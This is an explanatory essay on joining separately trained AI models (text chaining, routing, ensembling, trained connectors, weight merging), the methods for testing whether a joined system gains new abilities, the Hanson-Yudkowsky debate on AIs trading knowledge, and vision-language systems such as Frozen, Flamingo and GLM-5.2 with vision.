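# Can separately trained specialist AI models be joined into a system that does what none of them can do alone?

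## What does it mean to join two models, and what would count as a new capability?

The developers of an AI system can train one model on all the data they have, or several specialist models, each mainly on one kind of data, such as program code, medical text or protein sequences. Joining means making separately trained models work as one system. In a 2023 forum debate about "gluing" language models together, the main question was whether two models would gain anything from it, given that most language models learn from much the same text. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a gain. A system that handles both code and medical questions is useful, but its maker may only have put two models behind one interface. A system that could do something neither of its component models can do alone would be a much stronger result.

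### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model takes the string "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for each possible next word, such as 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". The software around the model picks one of these words, say "all", adds it to the string and runs the model again, and now "the" gets 0.77. The model produces all its output by repeating these steps, whether it is writing an answer, a translation or a computer program.

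The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin split one German sentence of 12 words into 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and models from different developers usually split the same text in different places.

A neural network, nearly always a transformer, computes the probabilities from the input. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. If a sentence has already mentioned a pond, its list for "bank" will differ from the one in a sentence about loans. These lists, one per token per layer, are the model's internal states. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add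 up to one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, 16,384 numbers in each internal state, and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

The "405B" stands for 405 billion parameters. Most of these are weights, the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. During training, a program gives the model text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, narrower body of text, and many specialist models are fine-tuned copies of a general one. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the internal states change with every input. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes the network's activations but not its weights.

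### Four places to join

Two models can be joined through their input and output text, their output probabilities, their internal states, or their weights.

The easiest way to join two models is through text, with model A's output becoming part of model B's input. This only requires being able to send text to each model and read the reply, so it works with closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Routing needs equally little access in its simplest form, in which a small extra program, the router, chooses which model receives each question. Finer routers choose a model for every token and need deeper access to the models. When models are joined through text, B cannot recover what A left out of its reply, and any mistake in that reply enters B's input. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists this error propagation among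 the weaknesses of text-level methods.

Two models can be joined at their output probabilities by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they give each possible next token. If A gives a token the probability *a* and B gives it *b*, the joined system gives it *s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*, where *s* is A's share of the weight. The models must normally have the same vocabulary, so that every token has a probability from both. The survey *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of a mismatch, in which one model's vocabulary contains "cryptocurrency" as a single token and another's has "crypto" and "currency". *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that handles such mismatches by making the two models agree on the string of characters, whatever tokens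 each uses to spell it. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes another, which converts both models' probabilities into probabilities over bytes, the small units in which computers store text.

Internal states are harder to share. A's list of numbers may be shorter than B's, and even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other. So the two models need a connector, a small trained part that translates A's states into a form that B's layers can use. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a connector that first multiplies A's state by a matrix to bring it to B's length. It then weighs the translated states by their relevance to what B is processing and adds the result to B's own state. If *h* is B's state and *g* is A's, B's next layer receives *h* + *C*(*P*(*g*), *h*), where *P* is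 the translation and *C* the weighing. Both models stay frozen, meaning that training changes only the connector. The connector can be small compared with the models. A matrix that takes 4,096 numbers to 16,384 has about 67 million entries, less than 0.02% of Llama's 405 billion parameters. The method requires access to the inside of both models and some examples of the task they should learn to do together. A related technique, stitching, uses only part of each network, feeding the early layers of one into the later layers of the other through a trained map.

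Weight merging combines several models into one. Its simplest form averages their corresponding weights, *w* = *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + …, so the result is the same size as each of the originals (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Model-GLUE*). The models must have the same structure and descend from the same starting weights. The shared starting weights matter because the units within a layer can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks that began from different random numbers may therefore have learned similar features but hold them in different places, and averaging them then blends unrelated weights. Fine-tuned copies of a common ancestor largely avoid this problem because they haven't moved very far from their starting weights.

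Researchers classify these methods in different ways. Feng and colleagues also count four levels, but they treat routing as a separate level and group trained connectors with weight merging. For the present question, it is better to separate connectors from merging. A connector can link models of different sizes and lineages, but both models must then run for every token. Merging requires closely related models, but the result takes no more compute to run than one of them. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) instead distinguishes "ensembles", in which the models have equal status, from "collaboration", in which each model has a role and they exchange responses.

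### Three grades of success

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50, with 40 tasks solved by both. Then A alone solves 20 tasks, B alone solves 10, and neither solves the other 30. The pair's coverage, the share of tasks that at least one model solves, is 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 out of 100. A perfect router, which always picks a model that will succeed if there is one, can solve only those 70 tasks, because every answer it returns comes from A or B.

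Wider coverage is the most modest grade of success, and adding a router does not guarantee it. The router's choice matters on 30 of the 100 tasks. If it chooses at random, it gets 15 of those right on average, and the system solves 55 tasks in total, fewer than A solves alone. The router has to choose correctly on more than 20 of the 30 for the system to beat A.

Higher accuracy on the same tasks is a different achievement. Suppose the joined system solves 75 of the 100. At least five of those are tasks that neither component solves alone, so choosing between their finished answers can't explain the score, but averaging their token probabilities can. Suppose there are three candidate tokens and the second is correct. A gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Each model ranks a different wrong token first, but the averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the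 correct token now ranks highest. This is a real improvement, but it comes from errors that cancel out. It doesn't depend on A and B having learned different subjects, and two general models with different weaknesses could achieve it just as well.

Joint capability means success on a task that every component fails alone because the task needs something from each. Suppose one model, trained on protein sequences, can tell which family a protein belongs to, and another, trained on medical text, can name drugs that act on a given family. Neither can name a drug given only the raw sequence, because the protein model has learned nothing about drugs and the medical model cannot interpret the sequence. If we add 20 such tasks to the 100, a router that sends each whole question to one model scores zero on all 20, however good it is, so its total stays at 70, now out of 120. Bansal and colleagues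 look beyond routing for the same reason: choosing between two models does not help when neither has the capability.

A system that passes information from A to B can do better. If A gets its step right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time, or on about 14 of the 20. Text would be enough in this example, since the name of a protein family fits into a word or two. Dividing the task into two steps is also a contribution, and an experiment should make clear whether a person or the system did it. Connectors become interesting when A's internal states contain useful information that its written output does not convey.

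To claim joint capability, an experimenter has to check that model A can do its own step, that model B can do its own step, and that neither can do the whole task alone. Without the first two checks, a failure may only reflect an unfamiliar question format. These conditions are easy to arrange with invented tasks. Bansal and colleagues concede that in realistic settings it can be difficult to say clearly which skill belongs to which model, and much of the disagreement over individual results starts with this difficulty.

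### Which comparisons must a claim survive?

The minimum test is to compare the joined system with its best component. In the example, A and B average 55, so a joined system that scores 58 beats the average but is worse than A alone. When the tests cover several subjects, the comparison should be with the best component in each subject, because a system can beat both models on the overall average and still lose to the code specialist on code. This comparison rules out that the system merely dilutes its stronger model. Adding a perfect router's score shows whether the system does anything beyond combining the two models' coverage.

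A connector has trained parameters, so it may have learned the task itself, with the specialist contributing nothing. To check this, researchers can attach the same connector to a different partner and train it in the same way. An untrained partner with random weights contributes no learned knowledge, so any gain that remains comes from the connector and its training. Researchers can also test whether any second model would have helped by using an unspecialised partner of the same size, ideally the specialist as it was before it specialised. Only the gain over both substitutes can be attributed to the specialist's particular training.

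If the connector learned from several thousand examples of the joint task, model B might have learned the task from those same examples without a partner. To test this, an experimenter can fine-tune B on exactly that data, with about as many trainable parameters as the connector has. A common tool for this is LoRA, which, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin ones whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of width 16 contain about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the experimenter can vary the width to match the connector's size. If the fine-tuned B does as well as the joined pair, the new ability came from the examples rather than from joining the models.

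Joint training, in which one model is trained from the start on all the data the specialists would have divided between them, is the most demanding comparison and the one experimenters least often have the resources to run. If that model equals the joined system, joining may still be a way to reuse existing models with little compute, but the claim that separate training followed by joining yields something extra no longer holds. Experimenters often train B further on the specialist's data instead. This is a weaker comparison because further training on a narrow body of text can damage what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A joined system may therefore beat the further-trained B simply because freezing its components prevented this damage.

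Finally, the joined system and the single model it is compared with should use the same amount of computation. Jurafsky and Martin say that a language model's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. A joined system often has more of all three than the single model. The computation needed to run it counts too. Two models of 7 billion parameters that both process every token need about as much arithmetic as one model of 14 billion, so they should be compared with that larger model. When models exchange text over several rounds, the comparison should be with a single model given the same total number of attempts or the same length of output. Matching the computation rules out the possibility that a gain came only from using more of it. A laboratory that already has both specialists can leave out the money spent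 on their original training, but one that is deciding what to train next has to count it.

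## Why did people expect joined specialists to be stronger, and who disagreed?

The disagreement is older than today's language models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called going "foom". Both expected machine intelligence to greatly speed up economic growth, but they disagreed about whether one AI would pull far ahead or a whole economy of AIs would grow together. The answer depended partly on whether one AI could use what another had learned.

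### The 2008 debate about trading what AIs learn

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected a future with many AIs, each as good as a human in its own field and none more capable overall than a person. They would trade knowledge and skills, and together they would improve in ways no single AI could. Yudkowsky admitted that he might be criticising a straw man, but his summary is an early description of what people later hoped to get from joining specialist models.

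Trade mattered so much to both of them because it affects whether a leading project pulls further ahead. Suppose there are ten AI projects, of which nine make one useful discovery a month and the leader makes two. If every project can use every discovery, each gains eleven a month and the leader's advantage does not grow. If no project can use another's discoveries, the leader gains two a month and the others one, so the gap widens, and it widens faster if each discovery makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky therefore described the difficulty of trading as a force for localization. His worry about humans did not depend on that difficulty, because he argued that even if AIs traded freely, people could not install the improvements in their own brains.

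In a closing post, Hanson agreed that the main disagreement was about locality. He divided an AI system into its architecture, which is its most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small modular features it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards and share that content, one project would struggle to get far ahead of the rest. It would need a long series of deep insights to do so through architecture alone. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), and Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough.

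Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. He argued that human abilities come from many specialised parts of the brain passing information to one another, so an AI with humanlike skill in only one field would be like an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He allowed for exceptions such as Deep Blue, the chess computer, which won in an inhuman, specialised way, but he expected an AI that could do biology research to be able to learn many other jobs too. If he was right, the AIs most worth joining would already be generalists and would have less to gain from each other. The argument applies less to narrow components, such as a model that only classifies proteins, because they are more like Deep Blue than like a biologist.

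Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned. A programmer writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of stored games, but not a database of what another program had worked out from them. The designs presented at AI conferences were so different that he found it hard to imagine any two exchanging even plain facts. Even a common design would not remove the problem. Suppose two AIs run the same program and both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, and from then on their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Separately trained neural networks literally have this problem.

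Yudkowsky made some exceptions. He thought closely related AIs might trade if their designers built them for it, and superintelligent ones would probably overcome the translation problem eventually. He also thought general algorithms would transfer more easily than learned content. But he expected a "hump" before any of that, a stage at which greater sophistication makes sharing harder.

Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in many forms and then converges on one. He said academic AI researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to write papers, while commercial software developers worked much harder to match standards. He added that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share enough standards to accumulate improvements.

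This is a good answer to the point about incompatible designs, but it doesn't address the apple example. Two copies of one program that learn separately can follow every standard and still represent an apple differently. A standard for content would have to specify the representations themselves. Cyc, the project that Hanson admired, came close to this because its staff wrote facts into a database by hand and knew what each entry stood for. A neural network forms its representations during training, and no standard sets them in advance. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for hand-written knowledge than for learned knowledge.

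The apple example also proves less than it may seem to. As Yudkowsky himself noted, two AIs that see the same apple at the same time can identify one concept they have in common and start to build a shared language. More shared examples would let them translate more concepts. If multiplying by a single matrix turns A's internal states into B's, and each state consists of 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 sufficiently different examples determine that matrix exactly. Noisy data would require more examples, and such a matrix may not exist. If it does, enough shared examples would overcome the language barrier.

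Yudkowsky also argued that as computing power gets cheaper, it becomes easier to share the data and let each AI do the learning again. Refuting this would require showing both that two systems can exchange learned content and that the exchange costs much less than relearning.

### The 2023 review and the replies to it

Fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a forum post, scored the two men's predictions by whose view would have made later events less surprising. It put Hanson slightly ahead overall and clearly ahead on trading learned content. AI developers had converged on neural networks and, to a great extent, on the transformer. Engineers routinely reused the internal states of BERT, a language model, or of networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, for new tasks. They had adapted language models to handle images without enormous difficulty. They could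 even average the weights of two differently fine-tuned diffusion models, which generate pictures, and get a meaningful mixture. The reviewer granted that people, not the AIs themselves, were doing the trading.

Of these examples, only the connection between vision and language bears on the apple problem, because it joins two networks that formed their concepts separately. When an engineer trains a small new part to read BERT's states, only BERT has learned anything beforehand, so there are no two sets of concepts to reconcile. Two fine-tuned diffusion models learned most of their concepts while they were still a single model, so they resemble the related AIs that Yudkowsky had exempted.

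The reviewer also scored Cyc as a separate point and gave it to Yudkowsky. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, but modern systems turned out not to need it. This was also a forecast about trading content, and counting it under that heading would have made Hanson's win there less clear. The failed forecast is weak evidence about whether trade is feasible, since developers may have ignored Cyc because its content was of little use to them.

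Several commenters disputed the verdict. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible". This commenter accepted that one model could train on another's written output, but not that it could improve by gaining access to the other's internal states. The commenter thought averaging weights worked only for diffusion models, because neighbouring parts of a picture are closely related, which might push different networks towards the same internal arrangement.

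Another commenter answered that researchers had also averaged the weights of other image models and of language models, and that the method worked as long as the models shared their starting weights and the early part of their training. The reply was that this condition was a huge obstacle because it would rule out sharing among the vast majority of large language models. Both points are sound, and both sides accepted the condition, but it limits only weight averaging. Connectors don't require it, and neither does training one model on another's output.

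The sceptical side then objected that connectors did not look scalable. The other side saw no particular reason why they wouldn't scale, especially given the cost of the transfer compared with repeating the original training. This is the right comparison for Yudkowsky's argument about relearning, though fine-tuning one of the models might be cheaper than the transfer.

Some of the dispute comes from the word "exchange". It can mean that model B permanently acquires what model A knows and no longer needs A. Merging can do this, and so can distillation, in which B trains on A's outputs. The thread's example of distillation was hobbyists who used text generated by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to improve versions of Meta's much smaller LLaMA. "Exchange" can also mean that B uses A's internal states while both are running, which is what a connector allows. B then loses the benefit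 when someone disconnects it. Yudkowsky was talking about passing on learned content in raw form, so he could count distillation as sharing data and doing the learning again. Distillation still matters to the question of whether growth stays local, because it lets a weaker project catch up with a stronger one. A later reader of the review suggested that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out, it may have been too vague to test.

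A commenter who also sided with Yudkowsky pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, as one would expect if Yudkowsky were right but not if Hanson were. This is reasonable evidence about whether joining is worthwhile, but it cannot show that joining is impossible, because developers would do the same if joining worked but brought too little benefit to justify the effort. It also doesn't show that growth stays local, since competitors who train from scratch can still use the same public text and published methods. The reviewer gave Hanson another point because an improvement to the transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

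One participant in the thread thought so few people had tried to join language models because most are trained on extremely similar, enormous collections of text and learn the same things, so joining them would gain nothing. In this view, developers put more effort into connecting language models to image and video models because those add something different. The participant would have been surprised if language models could be joined to vision models but not to one another, and expected that someone could train one model on code and another on other text and then join them.

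The overlap argument is coherent, and it predicts that the gain from joining models should grow as their training data become more different. But "no gain" is too strong, because averaging can still cancel errors that the two models don't share. The argument does weaken the hope that joined models could do something neither can do alone.

Together with the apple example, it also points to a difficulty that neither side of the thread raised. The more training data two models share, the easier they should be to align, but the less each can add to the other. If they had nothing in common, a connector would have no shared examples from which to learn the translation. The best candidates have enough common ground to be aligned and enough separate knowledge to make joining them worthwhile. A code model and a text model might well fit this description, because programmers write comments and documentation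 in ordinary language.

### Three claims that an experiment could test

The prediction about code was only that joining would be "possible", and a joined system can work without being better than its parts. To test whether it can do something neither model can do alone, an experimenter could describe an unfamiliar tax rule in ordinary prose and ask for a program that applies it. The text model should be able to explain the rule and the code model should be able to program it from a precise specification, but neither should be able to do the whole task. The code comments that help with alignment make this last condition harder to meet, because a code model that has read millions of them may understand the prose well enough to succeed alone. A text model trained on web pages has also probably seen some programs. The experimenter would have to filter both sets of training data, or at least measure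 what each model can already do.

A commenter who expected joining to work proposed a sharper test, which was to join a language model trained only on English to one trained only on Japanese and get an English-to-Japanese translator, using less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into training the two models. The commenter suggested connecting the first half of the English model to the second half of the Japanese one through a trained map that took little compute to train. One reason for optimism was that a simple linear map had been enough to connect a vision model to a language model. Another was that the commenter had made a language model answer English text in French by altering its internal states, although the commenter conceded that this model had already learned English and roughly what French looks like.

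The 1 per cent limit makes the claim precise enough to be proved wrong. If training the two models took 100,000 processor-hours in total, training the map must take fewer than 1,000. The map's training hours include running the frozen halves of both models on every example, so even a map with few parameters can still take many processor-hours to train.

A success would be harder to interpret, because neither model has any information about which Japanese words correspond to which English ones. If the map learns this from pairs of translated sentences, part of the skill comes from those pairs, while the models contribute their grasp of English and their fluency in Japanese. One answer in the thread was that two entirely different models could not work together without massive computing and the building of a new model. A milder reply was that someone could train a better translator from scratch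 with less than 1 per cent of the compute that either model had needed. The proposal does not include a comparison with such a translator. Joining the models would be shown to help only if the stitched translator did better when both systems had the same sentence pairs and the same compute.

The remaining claim came from a sceptic and was about plain facts. Suppose one transformer is trained on data that mention fact X but not fact Y, and another on data that mention Y but not X. The sceptic did not think the two could easily share their knowledge, and later clarified that this meant sharing internal representations after both had finished training. A router could send a question about X to one model and a question about Y to the other, so a better test uses a question that requires both facts. For example, X could be that an invented chemist was born in an invented town, and Y that the town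 lies on a certain river. Each model alone can then only guess which river runs through the chemist's birthplace. The models could still answer by exchanging text if someone split the question in two, so a test of whether they can share internal representations has to rule that out.

The experimenter also controls where invented facts appear, and can therefore train the connector on one set of chemists and towns, then ask the joined system about others that appear nowhere in the connector's training data. If the system still names the right river, the answer cannot have come from that data.

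## How is a vision model joined to a language model, and what is gained?

A vision model and a language model joined by a trained connector can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. Among the examples in the 2023 review, this pairing was the best evidence that separately trained networks can share what they have learned. How much joining them adds depends largely on what each network had already learned.

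### From picture to prompt

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers like a language model's internal states. Many encoders first cut the picture into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and the encoder returns a vector for each. Each vector also reflects the surrounding patches, so brown fur on a dog gets a different vector from brown fur on a coat.

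The connector converts these vectors to the length of the language model's states, and in its simplest form it is linear:

*e* = *Wv* + *b*

Here *v* is a vector from the encoder, *e* is the vector that the language model receives, *W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues joined an encoder that produces vectors of 3,072 numbers to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and internal states of 4,096 numbers. *W* has 4,096 × 3,072 = 12,582,912 entries, and *b* adds at most 4,096. The total is about 0.2 per cent of GPT-J's parameter count. The same *W* converts every vector from the picture, so a finer grid does not need a larger connector.

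The converted image vectors enter the language model's first layer, skipping the step that turns tokens into numbers. Merullo and colleagues' encoder produced a 12-by-12 grid, so each picture took up 144 token positions before the text. The vectors don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, because the layers can process any list of 4,096 numbers.

Engineers train the connector on pictures with captions. The language model receives the picture's vectors and the beginning of the caption and predicts the next token, which is the task it was originally trained for. For a picture with *k* vectors and a caption of *m* tokens, the training program minimises

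*L* = −Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *e*₁, …, *eₖ*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁), summed over *i* = 1, …, *m*.

The program works backwards through all the language model's layers to find how each entry of *W* should change, but it changes only the connector.

Hugging Face's *A Dive into Vision-Language Models* (2023) distinguishes putting image vectors in the prompt from bringing in the image at deeper layers. In the second approach, new cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers let each text token's state draw information from the image vectors. This requires more parameters, but the image does not take up positions in the prompt.

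### Frozen, MAGMA and Flamingo

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built an early system of this kind, Frozen, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They kept all 7 billion parameters of its language model fixed. The image encoder began with random weights and learned from about three million captioned pictures, with the training signal passing through the language model. Frozen therefore joined a finished language model to an encoder that learned from the start to produce input for that particular model, rather than joining two finished models. The encoder compressed each picture into two vectors.

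On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, Frozen answered 29.5 per cent correctly without examples and 38.2 per cent with four worked examples in the prompt. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a blind version on blacked-out pictures, and it scored 26.2 and 33.3 per cent, so the pictures added only 3.3 and 4.9 points. A language model can guess many answers from the wording of the question, so raw accuracy greatly overstates what the visual part contributes.

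Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model along with the encoder. Accuracy fell to 24.0 per cent without examples and 29.2 per cent with four, below even the blind version. The captioned data were tiny compared with the text the language model had learned from, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning on them hurt its ability to generalise. Oscar, a system trained on VQAv2's own questions, scored 73.8 per cent, far above all of these versions.

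Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021), in *MAGMA*, started with trained networks on both sides. They used GPT-J and the image encoder from CLIP, a system that had learned to match pictures with captions. GPT-J's weights stayed frozen, but training changed the encoder, a linear connector and a set of adapters, which are small blocks inserted into the language model's layers. An adapter squeezes a state *h* down to fewer numbers, expands it again and adds the result:

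*A*(*h*) = *h* + *λW*₂*φ*(*W*₁*h*)

Here *φ* sets negative numbers to zero and *λ* scales the change. In the final design, *W*₁ reduced 4,096 numbers to 512, so each adapter had about 4.2 million weights. Every layer had two adapters, and removing them all restores the original language model exactly.

The adapters improved results only modestly for their size. Across four question-answering datasets, the average score was 20.4 per cent without adapters and 22.6 per cent for the best of six versions with them, which had about ten times as many trainable parameters. The final MAGMA scored 61.5 per cent on VQA when given no examples, far above Frozen, but its training data included that benchmark's own training questions, which may account for much of the improvement.

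DeepMind's Flamingo used cross-attention on a much larger scale. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, froze both the image encoder and the language model, compressed the encoder's output to 64 vectors per picture or video, and inserted new cross-attention layers into the language model. In simplified form, each insertion changes a state *h* to

*h* + tanh(*α*) · *X*(*h*, *v*),

where *X* is the new block and *v* the compressed picture. The number *α* starts at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the system initially gives the same output as the language model alone. Training then adjusts *α* and lets in the visual information gradually. The connector that Bansal and colleagues later used between two language models has much the same form.

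Flamingo's largest version had 80 billion parameters, of which 70 billion belonged to the frozen language model. Training therefore changed at most 10 billion parameters, an eighth of the system but still hundreds of times as many as in the linear connector. The training data included more than two billion captioned images, 27 million short videos, and text and pictures from about 43 million web pages. Flamingo scored 63.1 per cent on VQAv2 with four examples in the prompt and 67.6 per cent with 32. It beat the best systems fine-tuned for the task on six of 16 benchmarks.

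Alayrac and colleagues tested which parts of Flamingo mattered by changing or removing them in a smaller version. They divided each benchmark score by the best published result and averaged the results. The full system scored 70.7. Fine-tuning the language model during training lowered the score to 62.7, as did using a weaker image encoder. Starting the language model from random weights lowered it to 57.8, so both trained components contributed. Training without web pages that mix pictures with text lowered the score most, to 53.4. Much of Flamingo's ability therefore came from data that contained both pictures and text, and joining the models does not account for all of it.

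### How much can a linear map carry?

Merullo and colleagues froze both the image encoder and the language model, GPT-J, and trained only a linear connector between them, for 15,000 steps on the same captioned pictures used to train Frozen. They compared three encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP had learned from full captions, NF-ResNet-50 from photographs labelled with categories, and BEIT from filling in hidden parts of pictures, without any text. As a baseline, they also tested an NF-ResNet-50 with random weights.

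| Image encoder | What it had learned from | Caption score | VQA accuracy, four examples | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Pictures with category labels | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| No picture | – | – | 37.0% | – |

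The caption score measures overlap with captions written by people and gives more weight to informative words. The trained NF-ResNet-50 scored more than seven times as high as the same network with random weights, so the encoder's training clearly mattered, and the connector had not simply learned to produce plausible captions. On visual questions, the trained version was only 1.8 points ahead, partly because the four examples in the prompt show the language model what kind of answer is wanted. Without those examples, the blind score fell from 37.0 to 20.6 per cent, while the system with CLIP still reached 33.3 per cent.

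BEIT is the best test of whether networks that learned separately can be aligned. GPT-J named the right animal from BEIT's vectors only 13 per cent of the time, but its wrong answers, such as calling a squirrel a rabbit, were on average about as closely related to the right animal as its wrong answers with the other two encoders. The linear map had carried over general visual properties but not the distinctions that words make. When Merullo and colleagues used a BEIT that had also been trained to sort pictures into named categories, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. They also trained simple classifiers directly on the original BEIT's vectors and found that the vectors usually contained less fine-grained information than those of the other trained encoders. At least part of the failure therefore came from information missing from BEIT's vectors, not from the linear map.

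The encoders also supplied different numbers of vectors per picture, and Merullo and colleagues did not control for this. The difference is unlikely to explain BEIT's weaker performance, because BEIT supplied 196 vectors, while the more successful NF-ResNet-50 supplied only two.

These results qualify the 2023 thread's argument from vision. A linear map can connect a vision model to a language model, but it works best when the vision model has already learned from language. CLIP learned its concepts with the help of captions, so they were not wholly separate from GPT-J's before the two models were connected. BEIT learned without captions, and its results show that training on images and training on text still produce some common structure. That structure can be too coarse for answering questions, since GPT-J did worse with BEIT's vectors than with no picture.

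Training more of the system helped little when the encoder was good. Merullo and colleagues trained their own copy of MAGMA on the same captions as the linear connector. Their copy scored 41.5 per cent on visual questions with four examples, against 40.3 per cent for the linear connector. On captioning, it scored lower, at 47.5 against 54.9.

### What can the joined system do that neither part could?

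An image encoder of this kind outputs vectors rather than text, and the language model cannot take an image as input, so neither can caption a picture alone. With two language models, one might already be able to do the task alone, since both accept text. A harder task than captioning is answering a question that requires recognising something in the picture and then recalling a fact the picture does not show.

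Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed Frozen a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and Frozen named the Wright brothers. The captions in its training data used general words such as "person" instead of people's names, so the language model must have learned the names in its earlier training on text. The encoder supplied the information that the picture showed an aeroplane. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues selected this example, and they needed about five attempts to get outputs of this quality.

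OKVQA, a dataset of visual questions that require outside knowledge, is a less selective test. Frozen was not trained on it and answered 12.6 per cent of the questions correctly when given four examples. A version whose language model had 400 million parameters instead of 7 billion, but was trained on the same text, scored 6.6 per cent. The language model's knowledge evidently mattered, but the system was far from reliable. With one example in the prompt, the larger version scored 9.7 per cent, only 2.5 points above the blind version.

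Frozen could also use a little of the language model's ability to learn from a prompt. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed it pictures of two kinds of object labelled with invented names, "dax" and "blicket", and asked it to name the object in a new picture. After five different pictures of each kind, it was right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With five invented names, it was right 21.3 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

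A more recent example starts with much stronger components. GLM-5.2 is an openly available language model that does not accept images. In *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, the model-hosting company Baseten describes connecting it to the image encoder from another open model, Kimi K2.6. The encoder has 466 million parameters, and the connector has 50 million, in two layers instead of a single linear map. Training changed only the connector, so GLM-5.2 computes exactly what it did before when given a text-only prompt.

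The connector first trained on 66,000 pictures with short questions and answers, going through the set twice. The training loss dropped sharply after about 58,000 examples (about 900 steps of 64 examples each). Baseten thinks the connector had by then learned to align the encoder's vectors with GLM-5.2's. Long descriptions had not worked as training data. Baseten suspects that GLM-5.2 would have worded them differently, so the loss was large however good the alignment was.

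The short answers also caused GLM-5.2 to stop writing out its reasoning when it received a picture. Baseten restored this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and again changed only the connector. No answer in the first four batches of 512 examples included reasoning. One answer in the fifth batch did, and after that update such answers quickly became more common. Since GLM-5.2's weights were frozen, it must still have been able to write out its reasoning, and the connector only had to produce vectors that triggered this.

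Baseten measured a score of 55 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a test of difficult questions about images from many academic subjects, and says this is about equal to Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It gives no score with the images blacked out, so it is unclear how much of the 55 per cent depends on the images and how much GLM-5.2 could have worked out from the text alone.

The joined system also identified a photograph of Stephen Hawking in 26 per cent of attempts, although his name appeared nowhere in the connector's training data. This resembles the proposed test with invented chemists and towns, because the connector had to convey a distinction it had not been trained on. The encoder must have represented something specific enough to suggest Hawking, and GLM-5.2 must have supplied the name. The most common wrong answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer,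 so the vectors seem to have conveyed "famous physicist" more reliably than the individual. One well-known face is weak evidence, and Kimi's encoder had already been used with a language model. A fairer test would use many people and an encoder trained only on pictures.

### Would training on pictures and text together have worked better?

All these systems get their language ability from a model that finished its text training before pictures were introduced. In *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to introduce pictures earlier. They took copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from several points in its training on 4.3 trillion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 28 billion tokens, nine-tenths text and one-tenth captioned pictures, and finally on visual questions and instructions.

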